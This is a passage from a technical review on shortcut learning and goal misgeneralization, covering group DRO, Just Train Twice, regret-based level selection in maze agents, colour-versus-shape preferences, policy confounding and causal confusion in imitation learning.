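| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | Strong penalty on large weights | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| CelebA | Early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | Early stopping | 66.0% | 77.7% |

The table makes the benefit on the image datasets look larger than it is, because strong regularization harms standard training. But the best group DRO results still beat standard training at default settings by about 26 points on Waterbirds and 47 on CelebA.

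Small groups also have a larger gap between training and test accuracy. With the strong penalty, the gap on Waterbirds was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added a term C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant they tuned. The term is about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Adding it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by another 5.9 points.

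Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, so someone must know the spurious feature beforehand. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by training two networks. It trains the first briefly in the standard way and collects the training examples that network gets wrong. It then trains the second on the full dataset, with those examples repeated many times. The idea is that a briefly trained network has mostly learned the shortcut, so its errors are largely counterexamples.

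Worst-group accuracy rose on all four datasets tested, including CivilComments, where the task is to recognize toxic online comments and the spurious feature is the mention of a demographic group.

| Dataset | Standard training | Just Train Twice | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 72.6% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 57.4% | 69.3% | 69.9% |

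On Waterbirds, the first network misclassified 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land. Waterbirds on land made up 19% of its errors but only 1.2% of the training set. More than half of its errors were waterbirds on water, where the background matches the label. Liu and colleagues suspect that the network got these wrong because all waterbirds are rare in the training set. Repeating them still helped, since leaving them out of the repeated examples lowered worst-group accuracy to 80.7%. The method therefore corrects for rare labels as well as for the spurious correlation.

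When Liu and colleagues replaced each image the first network got wrong with a random image from the same group, worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.7 points. The second network seems to benefit from the mix of groups among these images much more than from the particular images.

Like most methods of this kind, Just Train Twice still needs group labels to choose its settings. When Liu and colleagues chose settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 62.5%, about ten points below standard training. But a validation set of just 119 labelled images was enough to reach 86.9%.

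### Why agents need regret instead of loss

Applying group DRO to agents by training on the levels where the agent's return is lowest fails because some levels don't allow a high return. In a randomly generated maze, walls may cut the mouse off from the cheese, and then every policy gets zero. Selecting levels for the lowest return will pick these mazes, from which the agent can learn nothing.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* confirms this by experiment. Only 18% of the usual levels in Cheese in the Corner are unsolvable, but these made up about 80% of the levels selected for training at most proportions of distinguishing levels. The resulting agents did badly even on the usual levels.

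Regret solves this problem because it is zero wherever no policy could have done better. An agent that always runs right in the corridor gets a return of 0 both when a wall blocks the way to the coin and when the coin is in cell 0, but its regret is 0 in the first case and 0.99 in the second. Image benchmarks rarely need this correction, because a good classifier can get close to zero loss in every group. But a group with random labels would cause the same problem for group DRO as an unsolvable maze does for an agent.

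The minimax regret objective chooses the policy whose regret is smallest under the worst possible distribution of levels:

minimize over π the largest G(π, Λ) over all distributions Λ,

where G(π, Λ) is the average regret of policy π on levels drawn from Λ. According to Theorem 2, any policy within ε of the optimum for this objective also gets within ε of the best intended return in deployment, whatever the share of distinguishing levels there.

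If the policy can observe the whole level, some policy is optimal on every level, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of this minimum has an average regret of at most ε on every distribution of levels, including the one at deployment. The corridor agent that always runs right has a regret of 0.99 when the coin is in cell 0, so with ε = 0.01 it no longer qualifies, even though such levels make up only 1% of the training set.

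The guarantee covers only levels that the selecting program could have chosen. It is also weaker when the agent can't see everything. If two levels look the same but require different actions, no policy has zero regret on both, and this unavoidable regret can hide avoidable regret elsewhere. The guarantee also weakens in proportion to how far the search falls short of finding the worst levels.

### Searching for the levels that matter

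Two existing algorithms approximate this objective. Both keep a store of levels, 4,096 in these experiments, and train the agent only on those levels. Prioritized level replay (PLR) regularly draws new levels from the ordinary generator, estimates the agent's regret on each, and keeps those with the highest regret. ACCEL, short for "adversarially compounding complexity by editing levels", does the same but also makes altered copies of stored levels, for example by adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point. In the main experiments, these edits could make more distinguishing levels from those already in the store but could not turn a usual level into a distinguishing one.

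Like Just Train Twice, PLR finds examples where the learner does badly and trains on them more, without needing labels that mark the counterexamples in the training data. However, PLR keeps updating its selection, whereas Just Train Twice selects only once. Frequent updating is not helpful in itself. When Liu and colleagues collected the errors anew every 10 passes through the data, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 77.1%, compared with 88.6% when they did so every 50 passes.

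To estimate regret, the algorithms need the best attainable return on each level. The researchers estimated this using either the highest return the agent had ever achieved on that level or the return found by a program that solves the maze exactly. Such a program is feasible in these small worlds but not in most real tasks.

Regret-based selection was mostly more robust than ordinary training. In Cheese in the Corner, ordinary training needed about 10% distinguishing levels, but every regret-based method worked with 1%, and some with less. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three mazes at every positive share tested, down to one level in 100,000. At that share, the generator supplies only about 16 distinguishing levels in a training run of 200 million steps, so much of the robustness must have come from training on the altered copies. PLR with estimated regret was the least robust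 of these methods.

Regret-based training took about twice as long as ordinary training for the same number of training steps, because it has to try out levels before selecting them. Doubling the length of ordinary training would probably not close the gap, since much longer runs helped little when the share of counterexamples was very small.

The researchers tested one agent per method and share on 122 copies of a maze that differed only in the position of the cheese. Agents trained with more advanced methods succeeded with more positions, but some of them still failed when the cheese was in certain squares.

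PLR can't find distinguishing levels if training has none. ACCEL succeeded even then, but only when its edits could move the cheese away from the corner or the dish, or change the numbers of keys and chests. In those cases, the designer supplied the counterexamples through the editing program. The designer doesn't need to know the proxy goal to do this, but does need to let the right property of the level vary.

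ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than ordinary training in Keys and Chests. The estimate compares the agent with its own best result. An agent that always collects every key before opening the last chest gets about the same return each time, so its estimated regret is close to zero however much better another policy would do. The estimate can reveal the shortfall only after the agent does well by chance, which is unlikely on the rare levels, which have only three chests. The algorithm therefore failed to favour the distinguishing levels, and ACCEL's greater freedom to alter levels apparently worsened the result.

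All these methods assume the reward is correct on the rare levels. The researchers acknowledge that a designer's reward may well be wrong in unusual situations. Regret-based selection would then find the levels where the agent's behaviour conflicts with the faulty reward and train on them heavily, which could do harm. Just Train Twice has a similar weakness, since a mislabelled image is likely to be among the first network's errors. A designer who uses either method should check the selected examples by hand, which is feasible because the method has already narrowed down the set.

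### When training has no counterexamples

*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) defines the spurious ratio of a rule as the share of examples on which it agrees with the correct label. On the Waterbirds training set, the rule that predicts the type of bird from the background has a ratio of 0.95. At a ratio of 1, the correlation is complete and there are no counterexamples to reweight. A model that follows the shortcut makes no training errors for Just Train Twice to upweight, and group DRO has no examples from the missing groups. In experiments with completely correlated image datasets, *Agree to Disagree* (2022) found that several earlier methods did not improve on standard training.

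Diversification methods instead look for several rules that all fit the training data but disagree elsewhere, in the hope that one is the intended rule. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) describes a method called DivDis and tests it on versions of Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI that keep only the groups where the correlation holds. DivDis trains one network with several outputs. Each output must fit the labels, but training also pushes the outputs' predictions on unlabelled examples from the test distribution to be statistically independent. A little extra information then determines which output to use.

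Armstrong and colleagues applied the same idea to an agent. Their algorithm, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), looks for several reward functions that fit the training experience. They started with an agent trained on CoinRun levels where the coin was always at the end. They then had it explore 50 levels with randomly placed coins and recorded its first 50 steps in each. The agent moved mostly to the right and received no reward during these steps. From these recordings and the training data, ACE produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin.

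To let a person choose between them, ACE can present one typical image for each candidate, and the person picks the one that shows success. The agent then trained for 100,000 more steps on levels with random coins, using the chosen candidate as its reward. A "prudent" version skipped the human choice and maximized the average of both candidates. Armstrong and colleagues tested the agents on 50,000 levels with random coins:

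| Agent | Levels where it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves or jumps right | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| Prudent ACE agent | 65.42% |
| ACE agent with human choice | 71.70% |

The standard agent ran past coins and kept jumping against the end wall, so its 3.63-point lead over the simplest policy probably comes from avoiding monsters and lava better. The ACE agent turned back for a coin in the same situation. It led the simplest policy by 16.20 points, which Armstrong and colleagues describe as more than a fourfold improvement on the standard agent, but it still missed the coin in 28% of the levels. None of the four agents was trained with the true reward on randomly placed coins, so it is unclear how much of this shortfall a better reward function could remove.

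The comparison also favours ACE, because only the ACE agents trained on levels with randomly placed coins before the test. A useful control would give the standard agent the same extra training and reward it for reaching the end. Outsiders can't easily check the method, because the algorithm is proprietary to Aligned AI, the company of two of the researchers. The scores also can't be compared with those of Langosco and colleagues, who used a different baseline.

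CoinRun is an easy case for this approach because it has one obvious proxy and ACE needed to propose only two rewards. With more candidates, a single yes-or-no choice would not be enough. The person can also pick the intended goal only if ACE has proposed it.

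## Do agents choose between colour and shape as image classifiers do?

An experiment on agents can have the same design as an image benchmark and still produce a different result. If networks of all kinds favoured the same features, researchers could predict, before training an agent, which proxy goal it would adopt. Colour and shape are a good test case because researchers have tested both image classifiers and maze agents to see which of the two they rely on.

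### Texture, shape and colour in images

The best-known cue-conflict test set texture against shape. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) started from 160 photographs of objects and 48 pictures of textures, in 16 categories. They combined these by style transfer, which redraws one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 images, including a cat with the skin of an elephant. Four convolutional networks (CNNs) trained on ImageNet classified the images. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds, then clicked on one of 16 icons. The table counts only answers that matched either the shape or the texture.

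| | Chose the shape | Chose the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

The preference depended heavily on the training data. Geirhos and colleagues applied the styles of randomly chosen paintings to all of ImageNet, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these images chose the shape 81% of the time.

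Later papers dispute what this test measures. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that a network that recognizes 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures gets the same score as one that recognizes 80% and 20%. This matters because CNNs choosing freely among all their classes recognized only 4% of the shapes and 21% of the textures in these images. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that the texture also fills the background, and that the icons show silhouettes, which may have nudged people towards shape. They instead removed one kind of information at a time. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they cut the image into a grid of 36 patches and shuffled them, which destroys local shape.

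However, shuffling may do more damage than smoothing. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, compared blurred and warped images that had lost similar amounts of information about the category, according to a measure based on simple image statistics. All five CNNs they tested lost more accuracy from blurring, which again suggests that they rely more on texture. A network can also follow texture when it conflicts with shape and still need shape to recognize ordinary images, so the tests can give different results.

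Results on colour and shape also differ, and here the training labels seem to explain much of the difference. In *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017) gave an ImageNet-trained network images of an object and two others, one with the same shape and one with the same colour. The network's internal features for the object were closer to those for the shape match in 68% of cases with images from psychology experiments, and in 97% with photographs of everyday objects. Across 15 copies trained from different random seeds, the average on the psychology images was 63%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, although the copies had nearly identical ordinary accuracy.

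ImageNet's labels depend far more on shape than on colour, but when both features predict the label perfectly, image classifiers tend to use colour. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained three kinds of network on simple drawings in which colour, shape, size and orientation all gave the right answer. On drawings where these features disagreed, the networks mostly followed colour, with little variation over ten random seeds. Their explanation is that colour has a shorter description than shape, and that far more settings of a network's weights implement simple rules than complex ones. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) similarly reports that colour was easier than shape to read out from trained networks' internal layers, and shape easier than texture.

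An early experiment supports the idea that training data determine whether an agent chooses by colour or by shape. Hill, Clark and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents*, rewarded an agent in a simulated room for walking to the object that a word named. Some made-up words could have meant either a colour or a shape. "Dax", for example, always went with a black pencil. The experimenters then gave the agent the word "dax" and a choice between a blue pencil and a black fork. An agent that had also learned eight colour words and eight shape words chose by colour, while one that had learned 20 shape words and no colour words chose by shape. Hill and colleagues suggest that colour has an advantage when training is balanced because the pixels contain it directly, whereas the network has to work out shape.

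### A yellow gem or a red line

In the CoinRun and cheese experiments, the proxy was a direction or a place. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent in mazes where position could not help, rewarding it for reaching a yellow diagonal line placed at random. They then tested it in mazes with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent went to the yellow gem in 89% of 102 runs, with a standard error of about 3 percentage points, not counting mazes where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. As in CoinRun, this is goal misgeneralization only if the designer intended the other goal, which here was to reach the line.

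The agent's choice of the gem over the line looks like a preference for colour over shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) examined this behaviour in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* by training more than 1,000 agents and testing them in over 10 million episodes. They first found that the original images were flawed because the game shrinks each one from 512 to 64 pixels across before the agent receives it. This made lines invisible about half the time but gems only about 20% of the time, so an agent might have gone to the gem because it was the only object in view.

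To remove this difference, they redrew the objects in pure colours and used small mazes of 5 by 5 squares without dead ends. Training an agent now took about 40 minutes of processor time instead of 40 hours. They trained 100 agents on the yellow line, changing only the random seed, which also determined the training levels. Each agent played the same 1,000 test levels. Trained agents took about 4 steps to reach an object, compared with 96 for an agent moving at random, so the number of steps showed whether an agent was still competent. An agent heading for one object stepped on an invisible second object about 20% of the time, so even an agent that always preferred one object would score only about 80%.

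Most of the 100 agents still preferred the yellow gem to the red line, but several had no preference. When the line was green instead of red, many of the same agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. A rule such as "colour matters more than shape" can't explain this change, because neither line was yellow.

The likely cause is how images encode colour. Each pixel has three numbers, for red, green and blue, and pure yellow is full red plus full green with no blue. An agent trained to find a yellow line can therefore use the red numbers, the green numbers or both. The table shows the consequences, on a black background, for an agent that uses only the red or only the green numbers.

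| Channel used | Yellow gem and red line | Yellow gem and green line |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Both visible | Only the gem visible |
| Green | Only the gem visible | Both visible |

When only the gem is visible, going to it doesn't show that the agent prefers colour to shape. When both objects are visible, they are equally bright in that channel, so the agent can distinguish them only by shape. The same agent can therefore appear to choose by colour in the first test and by shape in the second.

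In the first tests, the mazes had textured backgrounds whose colours were unevenly spread over the three colour channels, which may be why red and green lines gave such different results. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds, and the results for the two lines became much more alike. Given a choice between a red and a green line, these agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. Agents that preferred the green line to the red one also tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line, as expected if they were using the green channel. This relationship accounted for 56% of the variation between agents (R² = 0.56), so the choice of channel explains much but not all of their behaviour. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, which suggests that it had also learned something about shape.

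Some behaviours were very rare. Among 512 agents trained on a white line, which is visible in all three channels, one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly competent. If one seed in 512 produces such an agent, an experiment with ten seeds has about a 2% chance of including one, and a 95% chance would require around 1,500 seeds.

D'Amour and colleagues had found the same effect of underspecification in image classifiers, where copies with equal test scores differed on pixelated images. Copies of the maze agent differ in the object they seek out, whereas Scimeca and colleagues' networks consistently preferred colour. Those networks had to tell several colours apart to give the right label, which is impossible with a single colour channel, while the maze agents only had to find the one object in the maze.

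### What agents value after one or two goals

Brown and Young asked more broadly whether an agent's preferences can be predicted from the goals it was trained on. Their training goals combined three colours (red, blue and black) with four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring), making 12 objects. They trained one agent on each object, then continued training copies of each agent on each of the eight red and black objects, which brought the total to 108 agents. They later trained another 190 with a second, worthless object in some of the training mazes. The tests added green and two new shapes, making 24 objects and the 276 pairs mentioned earlier.

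Nothing in training required an agent's choices between unfamiliar objects to be consistent. To see whether they were, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, much like a chess rating, and assumed that

P(the agent chooses A over B) = σ(score of A − score of B), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Scores fitted on three quarters of the pairs identified the preferred object in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. So 24 scores summarise an agent's 276 choices fairly well. This shows that the agent's choices are consistent, but the method can't predict what an untested agent will do, because it needs that agent's own choices on other pairs.

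Shape usually had more influence than colour. For instance, the agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects. One exception was the agent trained on a red diamond, which strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Of all the features, crosses had the most influence and black had the least. Black was the colour of the maze walls, so it did little to make an object stand out.

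Agents kept some preferences from earlier training goals. An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still had strong preferences for blue objects and for diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage of training strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, and the agent learned less about the new one. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued red more, and crosses much less, than an agent trained only on the red cross.

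### Predicting preferences from the training history

Brown and Young's predictive model, called latent policy gradients, gives each feature a value and adds up the values of an object's colour and shape. If V is this sum, the model predicts

P(the agent reaches A first) = e^V(A) / (e^V(A) + e^V(B) + 1),

where the 1 stands for reaching neither object. Training on a goal raises the goal's value until it reaches a fixed target. If each stage runs until the values stop changing and the maze contains no second object, the update has a simple form:

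new values = old values + (T − V(g)) · Kg / (g·Kg).

g is a list with a 1 for each of the goal's two features and a 0 for all others, and T is the target. K is a table of how strongly training on one feature affects the value of another, with each feature's effect on itself on the diagonal. The bracketed term is the amount of value the goal still lacks, and the fraction divides this amount among the features. Brown and Young write the equation with hidden variables w and a matrix S, but their version is equivalent to this one if the values are Sw and K is SSᵀ.

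The fitted target is 1.43. On the diagonal of K, the cross has 8.9, red 4.5 and the diamond 3.5, so a cross takes most of the credit from red while a diamond does not. With the fitted table and all values starting at zero, the equation gives these results:

| Training goals | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.47 | −0.05 | 0.97 |
| Red diamond | 0.80 | 0.63 | −0.20 |
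| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.03 | 0.40 | 0.82 |

The first two rows reproduce the exception for the red diamond. In the third, the agent already values red when the second stage begins, so a red cross starts with a value of 0.60, which has to rise by only 0.83. The cross shape gains part of that increase, and the old value of the diamond shape hardly changes. Reversing the order more than doubles the final value of the cross shape. Brown and Young observed such order effects in the real agents when the two goals shared a feature, but no strong ones when they shared none.

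The model has 57 fitted parameters, shared by all 298 agents. It predicts the preferred object in 79% to 88% of clear cases, depending on how one counts runs that reached neither object. Including the training history improves these predictions. Brown and Young measured the distance between predicted and observed choices, where zero is a perfect prediction. This distance was 0.15 for the full model, 0.20 for a version that used only the last goal, and 0.37 for random guessing. A version that used both goals but ignored their order did almost as well as the full model, so order matters much less on average than in the example of the cross and the diamond.

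A harder test was to fit the model only on agents with one training goal and predict the choices of agents with two. The distance was then 0.19, compared with 0.26 for the version that used only the last goal. So the model can predict the effect of a second training stage without being fitted on agents that had one, at least with the same network, training algorithm and kind of maze. Brown and Young trained each sequence of goals with only one seed, so a result for a single agent, such as the one trained on a red diamond, may be partly chance, and averages over many agents are more reliable.

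### Why the maze studies disagree

Langosco and colleagues' agent seemed to choose by colour, while most of Brown and Young's chose by shape. The objects explain at least part of this difference. A thin line that disappears from half the images represents shape poorly, while a cross was the most influential of Brown and Young's shapes. In their fitted table, red and blue both have more influence than the diamond, so a study that used only diamonds might have concluded that colour outweighs shape.

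The gem test and Brown and Young's tests also used different colours. Yellow uses both the red and green channels, so changing an object's colour in the gem test could leave it bright in the channel the agent used or remove it from that channel. Brown and Young's red, blue and green objects each use a separate channel. An experimenter could find out how much this matters by repeating their tests with yellow goals and many seeds.

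Brown and Young say the strength of shape matches a known bias of convolutional networks, citing Ritter and colleagues and *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks* (2018), in which a small network's choices depended much more on shape than on colour. This match is weaker support than it seems, because Ritter and colleagues' networks had learned labels that mostly depend on shape, whereas an agent that finds a single object in a maze has no such labels. Networks and agents with more balanced training chose colour. Image classifiers therefore have no fixed preference between colour and shape that agents could inherit, and it would be a mistake to predict an agent's goal from whether ImageNet networks prefer texture or shape.

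The methods of the image studies are more useful to a designer than their rankings. Before training, the designer can check that every object is visible at the agent's resolution and in each colour channel. At test time, recolouring the objects can reveal that the agent relies on one channel. For example, swapping red and green leaves a yellow gem yellow but turns a red line green. If the agent's choice changes, "it prefers yellow" is the wrong description of its goal. The designer also needs several shapes and colours, because a single pair can make either feature look dominant.

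The number of seeds should depend on the question. A dozen may be enough to estimate what a training procedure usually produces, but would probably miss a preference that appears once in 500 runs. A designer deploying a particular agent should test that agent, because results from other seeds may not apply to it. If the agent had earlier training, the designer also needs a record of the goals rewarded at each stage, and the test should include those goals alongside the new one.

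## What changes when the learner's own actions produce its data?

In Waterbirds, 95% of the training images show a bird on the matching background, and that share stays the same whatever the network learns. When an agent collects its own training data, the correlations in the data depend on its behavior, and its habits can create ones the designer never planned. A learner that imitates recordings of an expert has a related problem. Its training data are fixed, but once it starts acting, its earlier actions determine what it observes.

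### How a policy creates a correlation

Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2024), in *Bad Habits*, call the first effect policy confounding. Their main example is a small environment named the Frozen T-Maze. The agent receives a green or purple signal at the start, then has to cross the maze to the right, where there is a green goal and a purple goal. Reaching the goal that matches the signal earns 1 point, and reaching the other loses 1 point. Each step subtracts 0.1 points, so the agent should take a shortest path. After the first square it observes only its location, but its input includes past observations, so it can remember the signal.

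An agent that wanders at random needs this memory because it can end up anywhere after either signal. A trained agent tends to settle on one path for each signal, such as the upper path after green and the lower path after purple. From then on, its location indicates which signal it received, and the network can ignore the signal without losing reward. Suppose both signals are equally common, and the agent takes the upper path in 95% of episodes after green and 5% after purple. Then 95% of its visits to the upper path follow a green signal. This correlation is as strong as the one in Waterbirds, but it comes entirely from the agent's behaviour.

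At test, the experimenters put ice in the middle of the maze, which makes an agent on the upper path slide to the lower one, and vice versa. The signal and the goals stay the same, and the agent could have taken the new route in the original maze too. An agent that remembers the signal can still reach the right goal, but one that relies on its location goes to the wrong one. The agents used PPO, as in the CoinRun experiments. Their return on the icy maze rose at first, then fell once they had committed to fixed paths.

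To check the cause, Suau and colleagues gave the network the same history twice, once with the signal switched, and measured how much its action probabilities changed. After 10,000 training steps, the signal strongly influenced the agent's actions at the top right of the maze, near the goals. By 100,000 steps this influence had disappeared, and the signal affected only the first move. Waterbirds networks develop in the opposite order, following the background first and improving on the small groups later.

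### The definition

The formal definition uses a state representation Φ, which keeps some of the variables in a state s and drops the rest. In the T-Maze, s is the whole history, including the signal, and Φ(s) might be the current location alone. A policy π confounds Φ if, for some states s and s′ and some action a,

R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a) or P^π(Φ(s′) | Φ(s), a) ≠ P^π(Φ(s′) | do(Φ(s)), a).

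R is the reward and P is the probability of what comes next. Without the do-operator, each expression covers only the states that the policy visits. With the do-operator, which stands for an intervention, the experimenter sets the variables in Φ(s) by hand and considers every state that shares these values, including states the policy never reaches.

An agent that follows fixed paths always earns 1 point at the green goal, because it goes there only after a green signal. If someone places the agent at the green goal, the reward is 1 or −1, depending on the signal, which the representation Φ leaves out. The policy confounds Φ because the expected reward at the green goal differs between these two cases.

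The agent can come to rely on a variable that is irrelevant to the task. Suau and colleagues describe a grid in which the agent always starts from the same square and can see a clock. Once it follows a fixed route, it can infer its position from the time, so it could choose every action by the clock alone. A random delay of one step would then make all its later actions wrong.

### What makes the habit more or less likely

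Two more environments test the same idea. In Key2Door, the agent must fetch a key near one end of a corridor and then open a door at the other end. In training, it always has the key when it gets close to the door. In testing, it starts close to the door without the key. In Diversion, the agent observes its column and row, but its best route during training stays in the top row, so it can learn to ignore the row. In testing, a diversion forces it into the bottom row.

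Suau and colleagues compared PPO with DQN, an algorithm that estimates the return of each action. PPO trains only on data that its current policy has just collected. DQN keeps earlier experiences in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it, so its data come from both old and new policies. They averaged the results over ten random seeds.

| Training | Frozen T-Maze | Key2Door | Diversion |
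|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Test return rises, then falls | Same | Same |
| DQN, buffer of 100,000 experiences | Optimal at test | Optimal at test | Optimal at test |
| DQN, buffer of 10,000 experiences | Test return falls | Worse than with the large buffer | Worse than with the large buffer |
| PPO, 20% of actions replaced by random ones | No fall | Noise not enough | Improved |

The small buffer fails because it discards the oldest experiences first, so after early exploration it contains little except the agent's preferred paths. In the T-Maze, DQN could do well even with a small buffer if it kept choosing a random action 10% of the time instead of reducing this rate to zero.

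Random actions probably failed in Key2Door because a single wrong step cannot produce a counterexample. In a later version of this environment, the corridor has locations 0 to 6, and the agent starts at location 2 and must go left for the key. To reach location 6 without it, the agent must move right at least four times when it should move left. If each wrong move has a probability of 10%, four in a row happen once in 10,000 attempts. In the T-Maze, by contrast, one or two wrong steps can put the agent on the other path. A designer who adds noise should therefore count how often it produces the situations missing from the data.

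### Giving rare experiences more weight

The later version comes from Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, which studies how the learning rule affects policy confounding. Algorithms such as PPO make each sampled action more or less likely in proportion to a weight. One possible weight is the Q-value, Q(s, a), the expected return after taking action a in state s. Another is the advantage, which subtracts the average value V of being in that situation:

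A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(Φ(s)).

Researchers usually subtract V because it makes the updates less noisy. Suau shows that it also changes the weight of rare experiences. The advantage can be rewritten as

A(s, a) = [1 − P(s, a | Φ(s))] · [Q(s, a) − Q̃],

where P(s, a | Φ(s)) is the share of this state and action among all experiences that look the same under Φ, and Q̃ is the average Q-value of the others. The more common a combination is, the smaller the first factor.

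The table applies this to location 6 in Key2Door, next to the door, for an agent whose representation contains only its location. Moving right from location 6 opens the door if the agent has the key and earns nothing if it doesn't. The Q-values are always 1 with the key and 0 without it.

| Probability of choosing the best action | Share of visits without the key | Advantage of moving right with the key | Advantage of moving right without the key |
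|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16.8% | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 0.6 | 6.9% | 0.118 | −0.882 |
| 0.7 | 1.8% | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 0.8 | 0.3% | 0.015 | −0.985 |
| 0.9 | Under 0.1% | 0.006 | −0.994 |

With Q-values as weights, moving right with the key gets a weight of 1, and mistakenly moving right without it gets 0. The mistake doesn't affect the update, so the network learns to move right at location 6 whether or not the agent has the key. With advantages as weights, the mistake gets a large negative weight, and under the best policy in the table it counts more than 100 times as much as a success. This is somewhat like giving small groups extra weight in image training, but it doesn't require group labels.

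In all three environments, PPO agents trained on advantages did well at test, and those trained on Q-values did badly. REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm, gave similar results. Most versions of PPO rescale the advantages in each batch to a standard size, and Suau argues that this removes the effect. That may explain why PPO failed in the earlier experiments even though it used advantages. When PPO was run with rescaling, it failed again at test.

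Using the advantage instead of Q-values matters because each update uses a small batch, which may contain no counterexample. With unlimited data, the average update would be the same. Consistent with this, larger batches helped agents trained on Q-values in Key2Door and Diversion, though they made little difference in the T-Maze. No weighting can help with a situation that the agent has stopped visiting.

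The T-Maze result has a second possible explanation. Agents trained on advantages kept using a variety of paths, while those trained on Q-values settled on one path per signal, so the two groups differed in how correlated their data was as well as in their weights. Suau draws no conclusions about complex environments and says that the advantage gives no guarantee. Still, an implementation detail that papers often leave out, such as rescaling, can determine whether an agent learns a shortcut.

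### Copying the expert's last action

In imitation learning, the learner tries to copy an expert's demonstrations of a task. The simplest method, behavioural cloning, is ordinary supervised learning, with observations as inputs and the expert's actions as labels. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network that sees the dashboard can predict braking from the light, but it then fails on the road because the light comes on only after someone has braked.

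"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" adds the previous action to the observation, much as Colored MNIST adds colour to digits. Experts often repeat an action for many steps, so the previous action predicts the next one well. The paper uses two control tasks, MountainCar and Hopper, and three Atari games. In the control tasks, the previous action was an extra number in the observation, and the comparison networks saw random noise in its place. In the games, it was a symbol on the screen, and the comparison networks saw the screen without it.

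Suppose a driver changes action in one time step out of 20. A rule that repeats the previous action is right in 95% of the steps, in both the training recordings and any held-out ones. When a learner that follows this rule drives by itself, the previous action is its own, so if it starts by accelerating, it keeps accelerating forever.

All the networks reached almost zero error on held-out expert data. In Pong, the network that saw the previous action even had a lower loss than the one that didn't. But when the networks acted, those that saw the previous action earned less reward. They needed many more demonstrations to do equally well, or never did. de Haan and colleagues also reproduce results by Wang and colleagues on driving in a realistic video game, where one network saw the car's past positions and the other did not:

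| | With past positions | Without past positions |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on recorded driving (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The network with more information predicted the recordings better but drove worse on all three measures. The large spreads make the difference in collisions uncertain.

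*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this special case the copycat problem and treats it as a common form of causal confusion, since a learner with a memory can usually work out its last action.

### How queries and interventions help

The recordings alone may not reveal which variables the expert used. In MountainCar, de Haan and colleagues measured how much information each variable carries about the expert's action. The previous action carried 0.654 bits, and the two variables the expert used carried 0.377 and 0.707 bits. Picking the strongest predictors would therefore favor the previous action over one of the variables the expert used.

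Their method first trains one network that can work with any subset of the variables. During training, it sees the observation with a random subset blanked out, together with a list of which variables remain. With the three variables in MountainCar there are 2³ = 8 subsets, and each one gives a different policy. The method then looks for the right subset in one of two ways:

- It runs the policies in the environment and compares their total rewards.
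- It asks the expert what to do in states where the policies disagree most.

An image has no short list of variables, so for the games a separate network first compressed each screen to 30 or 50 numbers. Thirty variables have about a billion subsets, so the method estimates a score for each variable from a limited number of trials instead of testing every subset.

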